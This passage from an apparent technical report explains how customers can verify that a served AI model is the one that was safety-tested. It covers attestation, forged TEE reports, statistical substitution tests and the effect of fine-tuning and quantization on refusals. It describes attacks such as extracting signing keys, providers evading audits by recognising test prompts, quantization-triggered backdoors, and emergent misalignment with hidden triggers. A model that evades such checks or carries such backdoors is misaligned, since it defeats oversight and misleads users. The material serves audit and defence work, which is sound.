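Birkholz and colleagues point out that a server's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. The evidence can also be older than the signature. Suppose the company's server loads the assistant on 1 March and a customer sends a nonce on 1 June. The nonce proves that the processor signed the report in June, but v₄ still records what the server loaded in March. If an attacker used a flaw in the serving software to alter the weights in memory on 1 May, v₄ would not have changed.

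Cohere writes that its checks reflect the server's current state because the customer's program keeps requesting new evidence. The new evidence would show if the server had restarted with different software, but not if someone had changed its memory without the change being measured.

Operators can reduce this risk by limiting what can change after loading. Cohere makes the main file system read-only and allows only approved programs to run. On Google Cloud, Apple replaces the shared inference software after a short time. Schnabl and colleagues start every user session in a new virtual machine with cleared memory. Reloading 140 GB for every conversation would be impractical for the invented company, but if it restarted its servers each night, a change in memory would last a day at most.

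Inputs can also change how the system behaves without changing the measurement. In many products, a separate program adds the system prompt to each request before the model receives it. If that program runs outside the TEE, the prompt arrives as ordinary text and v₄ doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's one-line addition to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 would not have changed such a report. The company can avoid this by keeping the prompt inside the TEE and submitting its hash to the register. It needs to do the same for the classifier and its threshold. The company can't approve web pages in advance, but it can sign a record of what the search tool returned, much as Bicakci's design does for grant applications.

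### Wrong reference values and public logs

A report can match its reference value even when the reference value is wrong. The invented company tested build 4127 of its serving software. If an engineer later calculates the reference value from build 4131, every server running that build will pass the check, although nobody has tested it.

A dishonest provider could also approve a special release that copies one customer's messages, and give only that customer the matching reference value. A *transparency log* makes this harder to hide. Each approved release becomes an entry in a public hash tree like the one in the manifest, and the log's operator publishes the top hash. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes, and the customer recalculates the top hash from them. A similar short proof shows that the newest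 tree still contains everything in an older one. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so outside observers need to compare the top hashes they receive.

If customers accept only logged releases, the provider has to publish the special release where researchers can find it. But a program that accepts any logged release will also accept an untested one. Someone who wants the evaluated system has to accept only the release that the testers used.

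Cohere logs its reference values in this way. It also publishes the source code and says that anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hashes. An outsider can then confirm that a reference value matches the published code, but that code may still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. This type of flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. A server running an approved release with such a flaw would still pass attestation.

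### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge its reports. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

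The recorded data is encrypted, but server processors use *deterministic* encryption, which means the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An earlier Intel design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, whereas the newer one can protect a terabyte. To sign a report, Intel's software generates a fresh random number and works through it a few bits at a time, reading one entry from a small table for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues learned what each entry looked like when encrypted and watched which ones the software read. Watching a single signing was enough to give them the random number, and anyone who knows that number can calculate the secret key from the finished signature.

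The researchers could use the key to sign any report they liked, even though Intel's service rated the machine as fully up to date. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running GPU programs without protection. They extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

A provider with such a key could sign a report that contains the approved v₄ and the provider's own encryption key, then serve any model it wanted. The customer's check of the session would also succeed.

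The manufacturers have not offered a fix. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't correct the encryption on existing processors with a software update. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that these environments are supposed to withstand physical access, since their purpose is to let people use a computer without trusting whoever runs it.

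How much this matters to a customer depends on who can open the server. If the invented company rents machines from a large cloud provider, its employees can't attach a device to the memory without help from someone at the provider. An AI developer that owns its data centre can attach the device itself, so the customer has to trust the company that the attestation was supposed to check.

Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have started to verify that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular chips. Apple's 2026 expansion includes a log of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key should not be enough. Apple planned to introduce all the protections gradually over the summer.

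Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers. If a customer requires all the reports to agree, a forger has to defeat every TEE. However, every TEE then has to hold the weights and the test questions, so breaking any one would expose both.

Cohere's customers can also ask Intel for proof that its checking service ran unmodified code. That proof depends on SGX, an older Intel technology. Chuang and colleagues broke SGX's attestation in the same research, so the proof protects less against an insider with physical access than Cohere's documentation implies.

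### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would replace trust in a chip with mathematics. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For a request x, the developer then sends the answer y and a proof that

y = f(W, x)

where f is the model's calculation and W now stands for the committed weights themselves. The same method can prove a test score. The developer proves that the committed weights earned the score, then proves that the same weights produced each user's answer. A device on the memory bus couldn't help a provider forge such a proof.

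These proofs are still too slow for large models. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that they are computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, and that the time depends heavily on the model's design, the length of the text and the number format. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system for proving inference as orders of magnitude slower than a TEE. The 15 minutes it took to prove one training step of a small image model gives some idea of how slow these proofs are, although a training step involves more computation than producing an answer.

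The size of the calculation explains much of this. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, or 14 trillion for a 200-token answer, and the proof has to cover all of them. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's weights and calculations. The converted model can give slightly different answers, so the safety results apply only if the developer tests and serves that version.

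A proof covers only the calculation it describes. If the invented company proved that its model produced each answer but left the safety classifier out of the proof, users would not know whether the classifier had checked the answer. The company would also have to read each request to produce the proof, whereas a TEE can keep requests hidden from the operator.

An auditor could save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The company would publish a hash of every request and answer, and the auditor would then choose some at random. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer that came from a different model. As with re-running parts of the training, 300 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a company that used a different model for 1 percent of its answers. For now, smaller parts of the system are better candidates for proofs than the main model. If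 the safety classifier had 100 million weights, a proof for each token it read would involve about one seven-hundredth as many multiplications as a proof for the main model.

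## Testing a served model from the outside

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs work only if the provider sets them up. Without them, a customer can still send requests and study the answers. But even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt, so the customer can't tell whether the model has changed just by looking for differences between answers saved on the day of the safety evaluation and answers to the same prompts a month later.

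### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the serving software draws each token at random. If the model gives token i the score ℓᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

As the temperature T falls, the model becomes more likely to choose the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero it always chooses that token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

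In practice it often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server handles requests from several users together, in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other users sent requests at the same time. Different chips and software versions also add numbers in different orders.

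The resulting differences are tiny and affect the answer only when two tokens have almost the same score. Rounding can then reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Horace He also showed that software can remove much of this variation by always adding numbers in the same order, but this works only if the chip and the program stay the same, and large services use a mix of chips and programs.

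Testers therefore have to compare how often different answers occur. Any such test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real change. Which tests they can use depends on whether the service returns token probabilities as well as text, and on whether they have a copy of the weights.

### Tests that use only the text

#### Model Equality Testing

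*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of answers, one from the service and one from a reference, could have come from the same source. Both sets are generated with the same prompts and sampling settings. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same service on an earlier day, so the test also works when the model's weights are secret.

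To measure how alike two answers are, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let a be the average count for two reference answers to the same prompt, b the average for two answers from the service, and c the average for one of each. The test statistic is

a + b − 2c

If one model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same set agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but two answers from different sets agree at only 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester randomly divides the answers into two new sets, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give 4 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

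Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they altered themselves. The test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text), using 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It also had better than even odds of detecting a model fine-tuned once on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

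In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), all serving versions of Meta's Llama. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from the weights Meta had released, whereas a 5 percent false-alarm rate would account for only one or two.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test would not have certified a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

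#### A test based on ranks

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt several times, which a provider could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once and use ordinary conversations as prompts, but the tester needs a working copy of the claimed model.

For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from a copy of the claimed model. For each token in these 101 answers, the copy lists the possible tokens from most to least likely and records the chosen token's position. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these positions. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the copy's 100 answers, its rank is 0.73. If the service runs the claimed model, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to choose tokens that are less likely under the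 claimed model, so its ranks bunch towards 1. A standard statistical test measures how uneven the ranks are.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, their rank test averaged 39 to 64 percent, compared with 21 to 63 percent for Model Equality Testing. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. For two of the three models, the rank test's average power against the 8-bit version was about 5 percent, no better than its false-alarm rate. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with average power of 86 to 90 percent.

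#### B3IT and nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, exploit the variation in outputs at temperature zero. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie and make one token dominate. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easier to detect from a tied prompt and harder to detect from a prompt with one clearly most likely token.

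The tester needs no access to the model to find such prompts:

1. Send many random prompts, each about one token long, three times at temperature zero. Keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each answer occurs.
3. At every later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record.

Suppose a prompt splits evenly between two answers. If nothing has changed, the chance of getting ten identical answers in a row is

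2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

or about 0.2 percent. The factor of 2 is there because all ten could be either answer. Three identical answers would occur 25 percent of the time, which is far too often for an alarm, but the chance that all five prompts do this at once is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent.

The calculation depends on the even split. If one answer normally appears 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting it ten times in a row is 35 percent. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Ten requests sent in the same second may run on one machine under the same load, with the same rounding, so the tester should spread them out over time.

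The researchers searched for tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They tried up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one tied prompt on 76 percent of the endpoints, or 78 percent when they included models that would answer only after some paid reasoning. On two endpoints, the provider hid the reasoning, so the researchers could not read the first token.

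The comparison used AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher value to a randomly chosen changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On deliberately altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that used only text, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

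They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

#### API-TAIL and partial substitution

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. The routing mistake imagined earlier, in which a tenth of the invented company's users reach an older model, would look much the same from outside. Most answers would come from the right model, so the few from the wrong one would barely change an average.

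Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper that the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October, look for individual answers that don't fit. They also try to avoid flagging providers that serve the right model with a different temperature or default system prompt. As with the rank test, the tester needs a copy of the claimed model. The copy reads each answer and calculates

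z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t under the claimed model, Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer with a z above 3 has far higher surprisal than the claimed model's own answers usually do.

A higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the z values of the whole batch balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. The tester then counts the answers whose z values are still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. For short answers from one Qwen model, the limit was 7 out of 200.

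The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve their models as advertised. The researchers could not be certain that they did, because they relied on the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. When they replaced 10 percent of 200 answers with those of another model, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 cases. An audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took up to eight minutes on a GPU.

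The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one case, with long answers from the developer's own platform, statistical power never exceeded 7 percent, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. The invented company's routing mistake would be this kind of substitution. When the answers were short, 4-bit versions also went undetected.

Mei and colleagues report that Model Equality Testing and the rank test had zero power against 10 percent substitution in the same experiments. The comparison puts these older tests at a disadvantage, because the researchers raised the tests' alarm thresholds to tolerate every legitimate set-up, and neither test can correct for differences between set-ups.

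### Tests that use token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. If the model's probability of answering "yes" moved from 60 to 70 percent, this data would reveal the change even if the answer was still "yes". Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

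Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token in reply. This is enough because fine-tuning or quantization usually changes weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the probabilities on almost any prompt. Rounding also makes the probabilities fluctuate, so the tester takes several readings before and after a suspected change. For each of n tokens, let āᵢ be the average logarithm of its probability in the first group of readings and b̄ᵢ the average in the second. The statistic is

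S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If one token's average changes from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.11, S is (0.03 + 0.09)/2 = 0.06. The tester gets a p-value by shuffling the readings between the two groups many times, as in Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small models:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
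| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less able to detect LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less. The prices are for sending every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's rates. A test needs about ten readings on each side, so it has to combine several hours of data. The B3IT prices come from a different setup and are not directly comparable.

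The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with those of the day before, and reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, nearly all in models with public weights. They could not confirm the causes without the providers' records. When they asked about some earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

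None of the 37 was at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. In 2026 the system_fingerprint study recorded 129 different codes for that snapshot. The two studies cover different periods, and the strict alarm rule would have missed small changes. Still, the contrast suggests the codes can change without much effect on the model's output.

### Tests that use the weights and the random seed

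A tester who has the weights and also knows the provider's random numbers can check an answer token by token. Most serving programs draw tokens by a method called Gumbel-max sampling. From a starting number, the *seed*, the program generates a random number gᵢ for every token, and then picks the token with the highest total

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The random numbers follow a distribution that gives each token exactly its intended probability of being chosen. A tester with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so any disagreement must come from the scores or the settings.

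Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. The tester feeds the provider's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the score is the copy's highest total minus its total for the token the provider returned, so the score is zero if the provider returned the copy's top token. Suppose the copy's highest totals are 14.20 for "safe" and 14.17 for "secure", and the provider returned "secure". The score is 0.03, which rounding could explain. If the returned token's total were only 11.20, the score would be 3, which rounding would be unlikely to explain. The copy can process a whole answer at once, so checking an answer is several times faster than generating it.

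With an honest provider, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. Slightly altered systems often matched on more than 95 percent, so the tester has to average the scores over many tokens. Testers needed only 300 tokens to distinguish a 4-bit version of the model from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. Lower precision in the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

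Small changes are harder to detect when legitimate hardware varies. When the researchers treated several types of chip as legitimate, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the three models. On that model, another widely used serving program differed from the reference about as much as the version with reduced memory precision.

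Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so checking the output doesn't require the seed. Anyone can already check an open-weight model this way at any provider that offers the setting. If the provider also sends compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. Those samples show which model processed the text, but the provider could have generated the text some other way.

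### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester needs | Good for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text and a saved set of answers | A thorough check against an earlier date | Expensive to repeat often |
| Rank-based test | Text and a copy of the model | Tests that look like ordinary use | Misses 8-bit versions |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | Cheap regular checks | Unusual prompts |
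| API-TAIL | Text and a copy of the model | Substitution of some requests | Misses some closely related models |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | The cheapest continuous checks | Few services return them |
| Token-DiFR | Text, a copy of the model, and the seed or temperature zero | Checking specific answers | Needs the exact settings |

The invented company doesn't publish its weights, so its customers would have to use Model Equality Testing or B3IT. Both need a record from the day of the evaluation. The testers could make one by saving ten answers to each of 25 extra prompts while they run the 1,000 safety requests. A customer who starts testing later can find out only whether the service has changed since they started. The prompts should be ones that the assistant answers without searching the web, because a change in web pages could otherwise be mistaken for a change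 of model. If the company gives an auditor a copy of the weights, the auditor can use the more precise tests.

These methods mainly test the language model, so other parts of the configuration may change without affecting the results. If an engineer switches off the safety classifier, for example, every test still passes, because the classifier never blocked prompts like the letter "x" or a paragraph from Wikipedia. To detect this change, the tester also has to send some requests that the classifier blocked during the evaluation, if the provider's terms allow it. Some of these requests should be borderline, because a small change in the blocking threshold would affect only borderline requests.

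### Reading an alarm

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms a year on a single endpoint. In the log-probability study, suspected changes averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

After each alarm, the tester can repeat the test with fresh answers. If the two tests are independent, both give a false alarm only once in 10,000 times, or about once a year. An unusually busy afternoon could affect both tests, so it is better to wait some hours before the second. The rule of 12 standard deviations also reduces false alarms, but it misses smaller changes.

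A confirmed alarm shows that the output has changed, but the cause may be trivial. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in only 21 percent of trials. After a confirmed alarm, a customer should first check for such formatting differences, then read the provider's changelog and ask the provider what changed.

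The size of the statistic is also a poor measure of harm. A new writing style can change most of the words without making any answer more dangerous, and a model with a backdoor may answer almost every request as before. To find out whether the change matters, the tester has to measure the behaviour users depend on.

In 2025, Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, published a comparison of this more practical kind, which looked at how the model called tools when different companies served it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version. The measure was coarse, and 61 percent similarity doesn't mean that 39 percent of the tool calls failed. But a business whose assistant relies on tools would have good reason to test such a vendor before using it. The percentages don't show whether the vendors had quantized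 the model, made a software error or done something else. If the invented company's customers confirmed a change, they would also need to repeat the 1,000 safety requests, because an identity test doesn't measure whether a model gives harmful answers.

A clean result is more reassuring when the test has more power. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the provider has quantized the model, and uses a test with 77 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. After a clean result the chance falls to about 2.6 percent, and after an alarm it rises to about 63 percent. If the test had only 5 percent power against that change, as the rank test did for some 8-bit models, a clean result would leave the chance at 10 percent.

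### Providers that recognize the test

These figures assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. Zhu and colleagues describe a dishonest service as a mixture. For a prompt x, it gives the answer y with probability

(1 − q(x))·p_claimed(y | x) + q(x)·p_substitute(y | x)

where q(x) is the share of such requests that go to the substitute. A provider that recognizes the test prompts can set q to zero for them and to one for everybody else. The tester's answers then really do come from the claimed model, so no statistical test can find anything wrong, however many requests the tester sends.

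Providers can easily recognize some tests, because few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for a single token. A provider can also block such requests without singling out testers. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface, which makes log-probability tracking on OpenRouter more expensive.

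The rank test and API-TAIL are harder for a provider to spot because they send ordinary prompts once each, but the provider might still recognize an auditor's account. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works. They cite other 2025 experiments in which providers could escape detection by quantizing the model, randomly swapping in another model for some requests, or treating benchmark questions differently. Attestation could prevent these evasions.

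An auditor can make evasion harder by checking answers that real users have already received. API-TAIL and Token-DiFR both work on saved text, so the provider would have to choose a model for each request before anyone knew which answers the auditor would pick. The users have to agree to share their conversations, and the auditor needs the system prompt that the model was given. Without it, a test can flag an honest service. In 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

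## Why a change can invalidate earlier test results

A customer who has confirmed that a service changed still needs to know whether the old safety results apply. The results may still hold, since many changes leave behaviour much the same, but the old test can't show whether they do because it was run on a different configuration.

### What a clean result establishes

The invented assistant's clean result on 1,000 requests puts an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on its rate of harmful answers, at 95 percent confidence. For any number n of independent requests, the limit is the rate p at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5 percent:

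(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A service with a rate of 0.3 percent would give 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. To lower the limit to 0.01 percent, the company would need to test about 30,000 requests without getting a harmful answer.

The limit also assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 20 requests and rephrased each one 50 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the test amounts to only 20 requests, and the limit is about 14 percent. Grading errors have a smaller effect here. If the grader misses one in five harmful answers, the limit rises from 0.30 to 0.37 percent.

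After a change, the company needs a further argument to keep using the old figure. Let c be the share of requests to which the new version gives a harmful answer and the old version a harmless one. Then

p_new ≤ p_old + c

If isolation prevents the change from affecting any answer, c is zero and the old limit still applies. If the company knows only that 2 percent of the answers changed, c could be as high as 2 percent, and the limit rises from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. The true rate may have stayed the same or fallen, but the old test can't show that.

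Repeating the test puts an upper limit on the new version's failure rate, but 1,000 requests are too few to reliably reveal a small increase. If the true rate rises from zero to 0.1 percent, the new version still has a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, the company would have to send about 23,500 requests to each version.

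### Why a small change can have a large effect

A slight change in a model's weights can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and sometimes that choice determines whether it refuses. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the model scores "I" at 14.1, as the start of "I can't help with that", and "Sure" at 14.0. At temperature zero, it refuses. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 to the score for "Sure", the answer begins with "Sure" and may go on to comply.

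Tiny changes to individual weights can also add up. Let m be the gap between the two scores. For small changes,

Δm ≈ Σ gᵢΔwᵢ

where Δwᵢ is the change in weight i and gᵢ is how strongly the gap responds to it. Rounding errors point in different directions and largely cancel, so the sum of n of them grows roughly as √n. Training can push all the weights in the direction that favours one answer, and then the sum grows as n. With 70 billion weights, the second sum could be about 265,000 times the first, even if each weight moved equally far. Real fine-tuning falls somewhere in between, but the average change per weight is clearly a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

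The number of characters changed in a prompt is also a poor guide to the effect of the edit. The typing error that turned "do not run code" into "do now run code" changed a single letter but reversed the instruction.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In 2024, according to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues selected harmless examples that the model processed much like harmful ones, and found that fine-tuning on them degraded safety.

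Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that harmless fine-tuning examples may not need to be carefully selected to damage a model's safety training. They began with models that almost never complied with harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Another language model then judged their answers to a standard set of harmful requests, and in the worst case rated 85.7 percent of them unsafe. Random examples did about as much damage as those expected to conflict most, or least, with the safety training.

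The models' general ability declined far less. In a comparable experiment, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still answered ordinary questions could easily have missed the loss of refusals.

Guo and colleagues compared, layer by layer, the model's scores for words that begin a refusal with its scores for words that begin a compliant answer. Before fine-tuning, the refusal words scored higher by the final layers. Afterwards, their scores still rose, but the scores for compliance rose sooner and higher. The model still seemed to detect the danger, but this no longer determined its answer. Consistent with this interpretation, a few safety examples restored the refusals, and making every answer start with a fixed refusal phrase could cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50 percent without changing the weights.

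The 85.7 percent is a maximum, and in the main analysis the researchers did the safety training themselves. Commercial models usually get more safety training, so they may be less affected. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar maximum for models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on three such models from single digits to as much as 87.12 percent.

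Other studies found smaller or mixed effects:

- In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning for specific tasks raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.21 to 39.91 percent. These models were already failing almost a third of the time. An added safety module then brought the rate down to 28.44 percent, lower than before the fine-tuning.
- *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the drop was less extreme than after training on harmful material.
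- *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the same kind of problems. On one safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench, it ended up well below the original model's rate of harmful answers. On another, BeaverTails-Intent, it ended up above it.

How safety is measured may explain part of this disagreement. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused large differences in safety results. A company therefore can't predict from published averages how its own fine-tuning will affect safety, and a single benchmark might show an improvement when safety has worsened, or the reverse.

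### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a small set of chosen questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

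The insecure code alone doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect went away. The model had perhaps learned something from the original training data about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user. The strength of the effect varied widely between models.

Cloud and colleagues used the same technique to produce the malicious "teacher" whose lists of numbers corrupted other models. Training data on one subject can damage a model's behavior on others. If the invented company fine-tuned its model on code and repeated only the coding tests, it wouldn't detect damage elsewhere. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only in response to a certain trigger, a backdoor that ordinary tests would probably miss.

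### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. When done in good faith, its effect on safety can be slight. In tests of the Attestable Audits prototype, the 4-bit model gave slightly fewer toxic answers than the 16-bit original, but with 500 prompts the difference could easily be due to chance. The 4-bit model's multiple-choice score was noticeably lower, so the conversion affected that result more than the toxicity result.

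A dishonest developer can exploit the rounding. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, and the attack works in three steps:

1. The developer trains a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. The developer quantizes this model and notes, for each weight, the range of values that would round to the same result. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.
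3. The developer trains the full-precision model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range.

The published 16-bit model passes its safety tests, but quantizing it by the expected method restores the malicious behaviour. In a 2025 follow-up on the file format that most hobbyists use, the full-precision and quantized versions differed by more than 80 percentage points on two of the three behaviours tested.

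Only a test of the quantized model could reveal the behaviour. A signature wouldn't reveal it, because the developer did publish the 16-bit files, and neither would an auditor repeating the conversion and getting matching hashes.

### System prompts

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. To find its effect, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests on what remained. Anthropic says the line caused problems in combination with other prompt changes. A company that tests each new line against last month's prompt could miss such a problem, because the other lines may have changed since.

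Prompt changes at xAI had worse results than a loss of coding quality. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a rogue employee or a faulty update changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In the July incident, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that the faulty update had been live for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model. Someone could have tested the model accurately without xAI's prompt and still learned nothing useful about how Grok would behave on X.

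### Tools and agent software

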